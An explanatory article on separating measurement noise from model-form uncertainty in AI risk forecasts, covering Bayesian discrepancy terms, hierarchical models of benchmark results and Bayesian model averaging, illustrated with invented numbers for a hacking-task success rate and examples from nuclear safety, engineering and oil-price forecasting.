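# Model-form uncertainty and measurement noise in AI risk forecasts

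## Two sources of uncertainty in an AI risk estimate

An AI risk forecast estimates how likely an AI system is to cause some harm, or help someone cause it, and how large the harm would be. Forecasters usually start with a measurement, such as the share of test tasks a system completes. They then need a model, which is a set of equations and causal assumptions, to predict real-world events from the test result. Errors enter at both stages. The measurement may be off because the test had too few tasks or a faulty grader. Even if the measurement is accurate, the model may be wrong because real attacks and accidents do not follow its equations and assumptions.

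More testing reduces measurement noise but does little to reduce uncertainty about the risk model, so an error bar that covers only measurement noise can make a forecast look much more certain than it is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at measuring capabilities, without a risk model. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model and only a proxy for the hazard.

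### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI system passes 240 of 400 independent trials of a hacking task, a score of 60%. The standard error of a proportion p over n trials is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is about 2.4 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of the score give an interval from about 55% to 65%. But the forecaster wants to know how often an attack by this system would succeed against a real target, which is a different number.

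One way to estimate real-world success from the test score of 0.6 is to assume that real targets are about twice as hard as the test and halve the score, which gives 0.30. Another is to assume that an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and that the system's success rate on each step equals its score, which gives 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Applying the same calculations to the measurement interval gives a range of about 0.28 to 0.32 for the halving form and about 0.05 to 0.12 for the five-step form. These ranges do not overlap, even though each seems reasonable by itself.

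The law of total variance puts a number on this. Write R for the real-world success rate and M for the model form:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | M)] + Var(E[R | M])

E[Var(R | M)] is the average variance within each form, which in this example comes only from the 2.4-point error in the score. Var(E[R | M]) is the variance between the forms' central estimates. Under the halving form, the standard deviation of R is half of 0.0245, or 0.012. Under the five-step form, it is about 0.0245 times the slope of the fifth-power curve at 0.6 (5 × 0.6⁴ = 0.648), or 0.016. This treats the curve as a straight line near 0.6, which is accurate enough here. With equal weight on the two forms, the average variance within them is about 0.0002. The central estimates, 0.300 and 0.078, each lie 0.111 from their mean of 0.189, so the variance between them is about 0.0123. About 98% of the total variance therefore lies between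 the forms.

Quadrupling the trials to 1,600 halves the standard error but lowers the total standard deviation only from about 0.112 to 0.111. Even infinitely many trials would leave it at 0.111.

The equal weights are arbitrary, but the result does not depend on them much. With weights of 95 to 5 in favour of halving, the difference between the forms still accounts for about 94% of the variance. The result depends much more on how far apart the forms' estimates are. If the five-step calculation had given 0.29, measurement noise would account for most of the variance and extra trials would be well worth running. The example shows that model choice can contribute far more uncertainty than sampling error, but whether it does in real AI forecasts is an empirical question.

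### Noise, bias, parameters and form

Measurement noise is random error in a measured input, and it shrinks with repeated measurement. In the example it is the 2.4 points.

Measurement bias is systematic error in a measured input, and repeating the measurement does not reduce it. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 55%, but the automatic grader passes some failed attempts, which raises the expected score to 60%. Running more trials brings the score closer to 60%. With this five-point bias, the halving form gives 0.300 instead of 0.275, an error of 0.025. The five-step form gives 0.078 instead of 0.050, which overstates the rate by more than half.

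Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose form the forecaster takes as given. The halving form has one such number, the multiplier of one half. If the forecaster would accept any multiplier from 0.3 to 0.7, the estimate runs from 0.18 to 0.42, a range several times wider than the one due to noise. Running more test trials doesn't narrow this range, because none of them involves a real target.

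Model-form uncertainty, also called structural uncertainty, is uncertainty about which equations, variables and causal links are right, such as whether to halve the score, raise it to the fifth power, or do something else. Touzet and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between estimation error, which comes from a limited sample and shrinks with more data, and approximation error, which comes from the model itself. They give the example of a straight-line model of a non-linear system, which stays wrong however much data is used to fit it.

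These quantities are not fully separable even in a toy case, because the forecaster has to choose a form to learn how much the noise matters. The score's standard error is about 4% of the score. If the form halves the score, the error is still about 4% of the estimate, but if the form raises the score to the fifth power, the error becomes about 20% of the estimate.

A tight fit within one model form is also weak evidence that the form is right. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods for separating kinds of uncertainty in machine-learning predictions, using 13 datasets for which they had constructed the correct answer. Most of the methods tracked the posterior variance (the spread of answers that remain plausible after the data) more closely than the expected error of the prediction, so they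 missed the predictor's bias. A model that is too simple for its data can therefore be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" draw a different line

Writers on risk more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric (or aleatory), meaning randomness in the events themselves, and epistemic, meaning lack of knowledge. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, draw the distinction pragmatically, calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or better models could reduce it, and aleatoric if not.

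Measurement noise and model-form uncertainty both count as epistemic, though noise is easily mistaken for aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) points out that the shrinking error bar on an estimated rate is epistemic, because it concerns knowledge of the rate and not the randomness of each event. By that standard, the 2.4-point error and the choice between halving and five steps are both epistemic. The aleatoric part of the example is whether the next attack succeeds. With a success probability of about 0.19, that yes-or-no outcome has a variance of about 0.153. Uncertainty about the rate, from noise and form together, accounts for only about 8% of that variance, and the rest is chance. Reporting only the aleatoric and epistemic shares would hide the 98-to-2 split between the two sources within that 8%.

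The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the model. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter by a panel reviewing methods for earthquake hazard, compares a model in which earthquakes strike at random across a region with one that contains an uncertain number of faults in uncertain positions. Total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both, but the epistemic part is much larger in the fault model because it treats as unknown facts what the simpler model treats as chance. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. It also doubted that the label matters to a decision, because a rational person should bet the same way on a coin before it is tossed and after it has landed but is still covered. Model error can even be classed as aleatoric. *Position*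 (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, explains that one school calls an error aleatoric if no model in the chosen class can remove it, even though a better class would.

Defining epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind has a further problem that bears directly on benchmark scores: the definition doesn't specify which data should reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden coin flip determines the answer to a question, but all the training data come from a region where the labels are unrelated to the coin. The learner's uncertainty stays at one full bit however much of this data it collects, yet a single observation from the right region removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from a different source removes.

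The 400 trials fit both model forms equally well, and another 4,000 would too, because both forms take the score as given and differ only about what happens off the test. Ten attempts against realistic targets could help distinguish them. If three succeeded, Bayes' theorem would shift the weights from 50:50 to about 89:11 in favour of halving (taking the score as exactly 60%), and the standard deviation would drop from 0.112 to about 0.07. Young's proof covers the extreme case where the training data carry no information about the question. Real benchmarks presumably carry some, but Young also shows that if only a small fraction of the data comes from the relevant region, a sample adds almost no information until it is large enough to include at least about one observation from that region.

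Measurement noise and model-form uncertainty differ in where the error occurs in the calculation. *Uncertainty location*, part of the Dutch environmental assessment agency (PBL)'s guidance for its analysts, treats location as its own dimension of uncertainty, with separate entries for data and model.

### The division used for nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have used a similar division for longer than AI forecasters have. Their probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) map the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could damage a reactor core and assign probabilities to them. NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats the randomness of failures as already expressed in the PRA. It divides the remaining uncertainty,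 which is epistemic, into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about input values such as failure rates and human error probabilities. Analysts give each value a probability distribution and carry the distributions through the calculation. When the same data supply several inputs, the errors in those inputs are correlated, and analysts must account for this. In the five-step form, one score feeds all five steps. An analyst who treated the steps' errors as independent would get a standard deviation of about 0.007 instead of the correct 0.016.

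Model uncertainty arises when several approaches could represent some aspect of the plant and none is clearly more correct. One example in the guidance is whether a safety system needs one pump or two in a given scenario, which changes the model's logic as well as its numbers. Analysts typically pick one approach and check whether credible alternatives would change the decision. Drouin and colleagues note that analysts can include several weighted models, as in the example above, but that this is not typical. Where engineers have a peer-reviewed and widely adopted "consensus model", they may use it without considering alternatives. AI forecasters can hardly do that yet. Touzet and colleagues describe AI risk modelling as still in its infancy.

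Completeness uncertainty comes from what the model leaves out. Some omissions are known, such as when a plant's model doesn't cover earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. Analysts can often bound the effect of these with a deliberately pessimistic calculation. They can't do this for omissions nobody has thought of, so the guidance there is to rely on safety margins, layered defences and monitoring.

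The invented example has a large omission of this sort, because neither form allows the attacker to try again. Under the five-step form, a single attempt succeeds about 8% of the time, but at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 55% of the time. The equal weights on the two forms add up to one, so the variance calculation excludes repeated attempts. The standard deviation of 0.112 is therefore based on the assumption that one of the two forms is right.

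The distinction between parameter and model uncertainty isn't always clear. Drouin and colleagues concede that when changing a parameter subtly changes the model's form, one can argue that "no precise distinction exists". For example, four steps in the attack give 0.13 and six give 0.05, and a forecaster could call the step count a parameter or call each count a different model. The choice does little harm as long as the total uncertainty includes the spread.

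### A precise measurement of the wrong quantity

It is harder to say where measurement ends and the model begins. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliability, which is how consistent results are on repetition, from validity, which is how faithfully they represent the real-world phenomenon of interest. Even reliability is often undocumented, and in the studies of hiring tools they reviewed, 75% of results came without any estimate of variability. A score can also be highly reliable but have poor validity. Touzet and colleagues add that a benchmark probably reflects several capabilities at once, and that a system's behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to establish how it behaves elsewhere.

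Suppose the 400 trials were tidy puzzles, each with a known solution, and that real networks are messier. The score of 60% then overstates how well the system can break into a real network. If the score in the forecaster's model means "the rate at which this system solves puzzles of this type", the measurement is accurate and the step from puzzles to networks introduces a model-form error. If it means "the system's ability to break into networks", the measurement itself is too high and the error is measurement bias. The classification depends only on this definition, since the system, the test and the attack are the same in both cases. In the halving form, for example, the factor of one half could equally be a correction for a biased instrument.

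NUREG-1855 contains an older version of the same difficulty. When maintenance records do not show whether a fault would have stopped a component from doing its job, Drouin and colleagues describe a problem of interpreting the data for a parameter. They list among the causes of model uncertainty the need to infer how a component behaves under conditions unlike those in which engineers gathered the data.

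There is a reasonable case for defining the score narrowly, as a measure of performance on tasks of the tested type, and leaving everything beyond that to the risk model. Otherwise the same score would have a different bias for each use, and the evaluator could not report any of those biases. But under the narrow definition, the evaluator's error bar excludes validity by design. If the forecaster copies that error bar into the risk model and assumes the evaluator has already accounted for validity, the forecast will ignore the gap between puzzles and networks.

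## How a Bayesian model keeps measurement noise and model error apart

A forecaster can avoid ignoring the gap between puzzles and networks by giving it its own term in the equations. In a Bayesian model, the forecaster describes each unknown with a prior, a probability distribution over what is plausible before the data come in. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give a posterior. To separate noise from model error, the forecaster builds the model in two layers:

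observation = true quantity + noise

true quantity = model output + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the gap between reality and the model's output at its best parameter values. Unlike noise, it stays the same when the evaluator repeats a measurement under the same conditions, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model

The standard version dates from 2001, when Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, set out a way to fit complex simulations to physical observations. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes it as

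zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here zᵢ is an observation and xᵢ describes the conditions under which it was made. The function η is the simulator, θ stands for its unknown parameters, δ is the discrepancy and εᵢ is the noise. The sum of η and δ is the real process.

Suppose an evaluator could record how often an AI system breaks into real networks of various sizes. Then x would be the network's size, and η could be the rule "multiply the test score by θ". The worked example used this rule with θ fixed at one half. The discrepancy δ(x) would be the rule's error for networks of size x, and ε would be the random error from measuring the break-in rate over a limited number of attempts.

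Since δ is an unknown function, it needs a prior over functions. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over curves whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. They gave it a mean of zero, so the model is as likely to be too high as too low. A common choice for the covariance is

Cov[δ(x), δ(x′)] = σ² exp(−λ(x − x′)²)

where σ is the typical size of the discrepancy and λ controls how quickly it changes with x. Under similar conditions the discrepancy is nearly the same, so an observation at one point is informative about its neighbours. Far from all the data the correlation drops to zero, and the posterior for δ goes back to the prior.

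This structure lets the data separate noise from discrepancy, because the scatter among repeated observations at one x comes only from ε, while δ shifts them all together. The Gaussian process is a convenience, though. According to *Discussion: Why Model Discrepancy?*, in the documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator, the discrepancy term has no "true" value and is a simple stand-in for an extremely complex difference.

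### Hierarchical models of evaluation results

The noise in an AI evaluation has a structure because evaluators often run each task several times, and tasks belong to families such as coding or reasoning. Runs of the same task tend to resemble each other more than runs of different tasks, so repeated runs of a task are not independent observations.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present the UK AI Security Institute's framework for this layer. It has levels for repeated runs, tasks, subdomains and domains. In its simplest form, for one AI system tested in several domains, the model is

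Correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = dⱼ

dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The system answers nⱼ questions in domain j, each with success probability pⱼ. The second line converts pⱼ to the logit scale, which has no upper or lower limit, and the third treats the domains as draws from a common distribution. Because all domains share μ and σ, each domain's estimate moves partway towards the others (partial pooling), and it moves most where data are scarce.

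In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated score was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain estimates and has a wider interval than either.

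Luettgau and colleagues also compare the standard errors of the raw averages with the much wider 95% intervals from their hierarchical model, but this comparison shows little because one standard error either side gives only about 68% coverage. Two standard errors either side of the coding score give 44% to 50%, practically the same as the hierarchical interval. The hierarchy matters more for the overall score, where the prior has a large influence because two domains provide very little information about how much domains vary. The prior in this example puts 95% of its weight on values of σ below about 0.2, although coding and reasoning each lie about 0.9 from their midpoint on the logit scale.

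The case for a hierarchical model is stronger with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every run or failed every run. A beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success rate from a Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ) distribution, fitted these results better than a binomial model that didn't give each task its own rate. Here p is the average rate, and a small φ means that most tasks have rates near 0 or 1. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports a similar improvement on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on the agent benchmark Toolathlon.

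The effect on an error bar can be large. The standard error of 2.4 points in the worked example assumed 400 independent trials. Suppose the evaluator instead ran 40 tasks ten times each, and wants to know the pass rate on tasks of this kind in general. With m runs on each of K tasks, the variance of the average score is

[p(1 − p) / (Km)] × [1 + (m − 1)/(φ + 1)]

With φ = 1, the standard error is 5.7 points. Quadrupling the runs per task lowers it only to 5.5, while quadrupling the number of tasks lowers it to 2.9. Forty tasks is realistic because Cybench, a benchmark of professional-level hacking challenges, has that many. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia evaluated two open-source models on Cybench and a second hacking benchmark, using HiBayES among other tools.

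*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler ways of computing intervals. Methods that ignored how results were grouped gave biased estimates, which could produce spurious differences between AI systems. One of the simpler methods, the cluster bootstrap, accounts for the grouping by resampling whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. However, a prior makes an estimate more stable even when the prior is wrong, so stability is only partial evidence of accuracy.

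All of this concerns the measurement layer. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that hierarchical estimates can be generalised more confidently to new contexts such as real-world deployment. That is reasonable if deployment resembles another domain drawn from the same population as the tested ones. But if real networks differ systematically from puzzles, the forecaster still needs a discrepancy term.

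### Leaving the discrepancy out

A hypothetical example shows the problem with omitting it. Suppose observations of some quantity are 0.2 too high on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator who doesn't know about the bias reports the usual 95% interval, which is the average of the n observations plus or minus 1.96/√n. The last column of the table gives the half-width for an evaluator who allows for a bias, using a normal prior on it with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2.

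| Observations | Half-width, bias ignored | How often that interval contains the truth | Half-width with a prior on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.39 | 83% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 48% | 0.44 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.40 |

With 25 observations, the bias is as large as one standard error, and the interval usually still contains the truth. With 400, the bias is four standard errors. More data therefore narrows the evaluator's interval and makes it miss the truth more often.

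This is a problem for any rule that ends data collection once the interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes such a rule for AI evaluations, based on hierarchical Bayesian intervals. The rule is a sensible way to save money when reducing noise. But in the invented case, an evaluator who stopped at a half-width of 0.1 would have collected about 385 observations, and at that point the interval contains the truth about 2.5% of the time.

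With the prior on the bias, the half-width is 1.96 × √(1/n + 0.2²), which never falls below about 0.39. This is the half-width from 25 unbiased observations, so adding more biased observations can never make the estimate more precise than that. The wider interval can still be unreliable if the prior understates the bias. If the bias were really 0.5, the interval would contain the truth only about 3% of the time at 400 observations.

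### Where the posterior goes when the model is wrong

The general result uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a model's distribution is from the true one:

KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = E₀[log p₀(X) − log p_θ(X)]

Here p₀ is the true distribution of the data, p_θ is the model's distribution with parameter θ, and E₀ is an average over data from p₀. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that even when no parameter value makes the model match p₀, the posterior concentrates near the value with the smallest divergence. The proof assumes independent observations and places conditions on the prior and the complexity of the model.

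This happens because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and the average log-likelihood per observation is highest where the divergence is smallest. Small differences per observation add up. In the invented case, the divergence is 0.2²/2 = 0.02 at the true value and zero at the value 0.2 above it. After 400 observations, the expected log-odds are 400 × 0.02 = 8, or about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong value. Zero divergence also means that the wrong value reproduces the distribution of the data perfectly, so no check of the model's fit could reveal the bias.

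The width of the posterior can be wrong too. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) show that with enough data the posterior is approximately normal and centred on a good estimate of the closest value. But its spread needn't match how much that estimate varies from sample to sample. Their example is a model that assumes a variance of 1 for data whose true variance is σ². The 95% interval then has a half-width of 1.96/√n instead of 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval covers the closest value about 67% of the time, and if σ is 0.5, nearly always.

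An evaluator who treats repeated runs as independent makes the same kind of error. Suppose a system always passes or always fails each of 40 tasks, and the evaluator runs each task ten times. A nominal 95% interval that treats the 400 runs as independent covers the pass rate on such tasks only about 46% of the time. A hierarchical model doesn't guarantee correct coverage. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) considers hierarchical models in which the analyst substitutes normal distributions for the true ones. The posterior still converges on the true parameter, but its intervals need not have the stated coverage, even with unlimited data.

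### The simple machine

*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) tests the discrepancy term on a problem with a known answer. A machine turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, but the real machine loses some work to friction, so its actual output is y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Physically, β is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, and its true value is 0.65.

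In a 2015 talk, O'Hagan gave the results of fitting the straight line with no discrepancy term. For efforts from 0.1 to 4, the estimate of β was 0.562 with 11 observations and 0.571 with 91, and the posterior standard deviation fell from 0.029 to 0.012. The true value was about 3 standard deviations from the estimate in the smaller sample and more than 6 in the larger. With unlimited data, the estimate would be 0.565, with no uncertainty. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts observed. Unlimited data gives 0.605 for efforts from 0.1 to 2, and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6.

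The predictions are wrong as well. With β at 0.571, the line gives 0.86 at x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, where the true output is 0.91. At x = 6, outside the range, it gives 3.43 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, but the true output is 3.00. With the correct efficiency of 0.65, the line would give 3.90 at x = 6, which is even further from the true output. Learning the true value of a parameter can therefore make a forecast worse if the equation is wrong.

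Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a zero-mean Gaussian process for the discrepancy. Predictions at x = 1.5 became accurate and improved with more data. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed 0.65. At x = 6 the prediction was acceptable, though more data didn't improve it because all the data lay below 4. O'Hagan reports that predictions deteriorate further out, where the fit contains no information about the discrepancy and reverts to the straight line.

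Finally, they gave the discrepancy a prior based on what an engineer would know about friction. It set the discrepancy and its slope to zero at zero effort, and made the slope negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The analysis recovered the true efficiency only with realistic priors of this kind. O'Hagan says extrapolation requires still better prior knowledge, because the forecaster has to know how the discrepancy behaves outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

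O'Hagan's other example is closer to forecasting a trend. An object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. He fitted a plausible but wrong curve, without a discrepancy term, to 91 observations from before the temperature peaked. The curve predicted a maximum temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the true maximum was 12.2. With observations that extended well past the peak, the estimated maximum fell to 11.9, but the estimated initial heating rate rose from 10.6 to 12.8, further from its true value of 10.

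### Why data alone cannot divide the misfit

The main objection to Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach is that the data determine only the sum of model output and discrepancy. For any value of θ, some δ(x) makes the sum match reality exactly. We can describe the machine as having an efficiency of 0.65 and losses from friction, or an efficiency of 0.5 and a discrepancy that makes up the difference. Both descriptions would fit equally well even with unlimited observations, so θ and δ are not identifiable.

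The prior then determines how to divide the misfit between the true quantity and the bias. Suppose the average of very many observations is 0.5 above what the evaluator expected. If the evaluator's prior standard deviation is 0.4 for the true quantity and 0.2 for the bias, an evaluator applying Bayes' theorem will attribute 0.4 of the 0.5 to the quantity and 0.1 to the bias. An evaluator with the two standard deviations swapped would attribute 0.1 to the quantity and 0.4 to the bias, and more observations of the same kind would never settle the disagreement.

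One reason to include the discrepancy term, even though the answer depends so much on the prior, is that leaving it out amounts to a very strong prior that the discrepancy is exactly zero. Some forecasts also don't require separating the discrepancy from the model's output. Interpolation worked in the simple machine because it depends only on the sum of the two. Most risk forecasts do require the separation, because they extrapolate from tests to the world.

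A forecaster could try to shrink the discrepancy with a more detailed model, for example by adding steps for detection and repeated attempts. But each added step has uncertain parameters that someone must estimate. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, describe the same trade-off between errors from simplification and errors from uncertain parameters in models of the human body.

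### What AI evaluators can do about it

Replicated measurements are the easiest remedy to obtain. According to mogp-emulator's *Discussion: Formal Assessment of Model Discrepancy*, ten repeats at each of 12 settings in a spot-welding example should give quite precise estimates of both the noise variance and the parameters of the discrepancy's distribution. AI evaluators can repeat runs if they can afford to, although Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. But replication does not show how much of the remaining misfit comes from the model's parameter values and how much from discrepancy.

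Informative priors can do that, but they require knowledge that AI evaluators mostly lack. In the simple machine, we know that friction reduces output. In the hacking example, messy real networks should make the true success rate lower than the test score, while attackers who retry or build better tools would make it higher, so even the sign of the discrepancy is uncertain. Experience with earlier systems could help. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) gives the model of each individual's circulation its own discrepancy and shares information between individuals. If evaluators had both test scores and field results for several past AI systems, they could base a prior for the next system on the gaps between the two.

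The most promising remedy is to add a second kind of data whose errors differ from those of the first. In the invented case with 400 biased observations and a prior on the bias, adding 25 unbiased observations would cut the half-width from 0.40 to 0.28, well below the floor of 0.39. Engineers have also used this idea. *Learning Model Discrepancy of an Electric Motor with Bayesian Inference* cites 2012 work by Arendt, Apley and colleagues on using several measured responses to improve identifiability.

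The second source helps only if the model includes the discrepancy. *Multiple constraints in inverse problems* (Wutzler, 2016) shows that without precautions, a joint fit adjusts the parameters to match whichever source has the most records. *Efficient treatment of model discrepancy by Gaussian Processes* (Wutzler, 2018) adds that analysts who don't account properly for discrepancies underestimate the posterior uncertainty. If an evaluator simply pooled the 400 biased and 25 unbiased observations, the average would still be about 0.19 too high, and the 95% interval would contain the true value only about 3% of the time. AI evaluators are likely to face this imbalance, since benchmark runs are usually much cheaper than realistic trials.

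Evaluators can collect some kinds of second data. They can measure grader bias by having experts regrade a random sample of transcripts. They can study the step from puzzles to networks by running trials on realistic simulated networks or by measuring how much an AI system helps human attackers. Luettgau and colleagues suggest future work on predicting red-teaming and uplift results from automated tests. Simulated networks and study participants differ from real targets and attackers, so these trials and studies also need discrepancy terms, though probably smaller ones. Observations of real attacks would be the most direct evidence, but evaluators can't stage attacks on unwilling targets, and the incidents that become public are not a random sample of attempts.

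## Combining several possible models

A discrepancy term allows for the error in one model. A forecaster with several plausible models, such as the halving and five-step forms, can instead keep them all and weight their forecasts, usually by Bayesian model averaging, the standard method. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) recommends this over the common practice of picking the best-fitting model and then calculating as if it were known to be correct.

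### How Bayesian model averaging works

The forecaster lists candidate models S₁ to Sₘ and gives each a prior probability p(Sᵢ). The next step is to calculate each model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data x under that model, averaged over the prior for its parameters θᵢ:

p(x | Sᵢ) = ∫ p(x | θᵢ, Sᵢ) p(θᵢ | Sᵢ) dθᵢ

Bayes' theorem turns these into posterior weights:

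wᵢ = p(Sᵢ) p(x | Sᵢ) / Σⱼ p(Sⱼ) p(x | Sⱼ)

The forecast for an unknown y is then a mixture of the models' forecasts:

p(y | x) = Σ wᵢ p(y | x, Sᵢ)

If model i's forecast has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the mixture has mean μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ and variance

Var(y | x) = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

This is the earlier split into variance within models and variance between them, except that the weights now depend on the data.

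In the earlier case, three of ten realistic attacks succeeded. We again treat the test score of 60% as exact, but add a third model to the halving and five-step forms. In this model, the test score is uninformative and every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Each model has a prior probability of one third. The marginal likelihood for each of the first two models is the binomial probability of three successes in ten. The marginal likelihood for the third is the average of that probability over all possible rates, which is 1/11.

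| Model | Marginal likelihood | Posterior weight | Mean success rate | Standard deviation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 0.267 | 68.5% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Five-step | 0.032 | 8.2% | 0.08 | 0 |
| Any rate | 0.091 | 23.3% | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The mixture has a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.09. About half the variance is between the models, and the rest is within the third model.

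The third model gets only a third of the halving form's weight, even though it includes 0.30 as a possible rate, because it also allows rates such as 0.9, which fit the data very badly and lower its average likelihood. Marginal likelihoods penalise flexibility in this way, but the size of the penalty depends on the prior. If the third model allowed only rates below 0.5, its weight would rise from 23% to 35%, but its mean would move only from 0.33 to 0.30.

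### The 1980 oil-price forecasts

In Draper's main example, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts in 1980 to forecast world oil prices. The group ran each of ten econometric models under 12 scenarios with different assumptions about supply, demand and growth. Their report concentrated on a "reference" scenario, which they described as a plausible median case. Under this scenario, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel. Draper calculates that the spread among the models implied 90% limits of about $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13.

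The group warned readers not to treat the reference scenario as a forecast. But it also concluded that most of the uncertainty was about how fast prices would rise, not whether they would.

Draper redid the calculation with all 12 scenarios. He gave the ten models equal weight, the reference scenario a probability of 32%, and the others 4% or 8% each, depending on how many unusual conditions they required. The scenario averages ranged from $29, under optimistic assumptions, to $121, when OPEC production fell and demand responded weakly to price. The group had not estimated how far off each model's forecast might be if the scenario were right, so Draper assumed a standard deviation of 25% of the forecast.

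The combined forecast had a mean of $46 and a standard deviation of $30. Its 90% interval ran from $20 to $92, three times as wide as the original. Differences between scenarios and differences between models each contributed about 40% of the variance, and the assumed forecast error contributed the other 20%.

Even so, $13 was below the new distribution's 1% point of $14. Draper argues that the wider forecast would still have led people to hedge much more, since it made $13 unlikely but possible, and that all the information needed to produce it was available in 1980. That is a good argument for preferring it to the narrow one, but most of the widening was in the wrong direction. The upper limit rose by $41, while the lower limit fell by only $7. On Draper's figures, more than three-quarters of the variance between scenarios comes from two scenarios with a combined weight of 8%, in which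 OPEC production drops and the price reaches $82 or $121. Averaging widens a forecast where the candidates disagree, and here every scenario average was more than twice the actual price.

The weights in this example came from judgement, not marginal likelihoods. In the published discussion of the paper, the statistician David Cox asked where such prior probabilities would come from and warned of "bogus quantification". He had forecast AIDS cases in England and Wales by showing the results of 11 models with two pages of discussion, and he saw no need to average them. Another discussant, Peter Donnelly, replied in effect that decisions often depend on how uncertain the forecast is, so a list of models without comment on their plausibility isn't enough. Draper comes close to a compromise, since he wants readers to see each model's forecast and weight as well as the average.

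### When no candidate is true

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if one of the candidate models generated the data, and M-open if none did. In an M-closed problem, the true model's weight tends to 1 as data accumulate. In an M-open problem, the weight usually still concentrates on one model, the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, just as the posterior within a single wrong model concentrates near the closest parameter value. AI risk models are surely M-open, since nobody thinks that real attackers follow the halving rule or the five-step rule exactly.

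The weight can collapse onto one model even when two models are equally wrong. Suppose a system's true success rate is 50%, one model fixes it at 40%, and another fixes it at 60%. With equal weights, the averaged forecast is 50%, which is correct. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. One of the models has more than 99% of the weight in about 27% of possible datasets after 100 trials, 58% after 400, and 91% after 10,000. In those datasets the forecast is almost exactly 40% or 60%, and chance determines which.

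Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in published work. A well-known macroeconomics study compared nine versions of a model of the economy and gave one a weight of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and recalculated the weights. In 35% of the resamples, a single version had more than 99% of the weight, but it was not always the same version, and five different ones reached that level. In a brain-imaging study with 25 participants, the original analysis gave a probability of 1.00 that sound signals entered a network through one particular region, but some resamples gave conclusive support to a different region.

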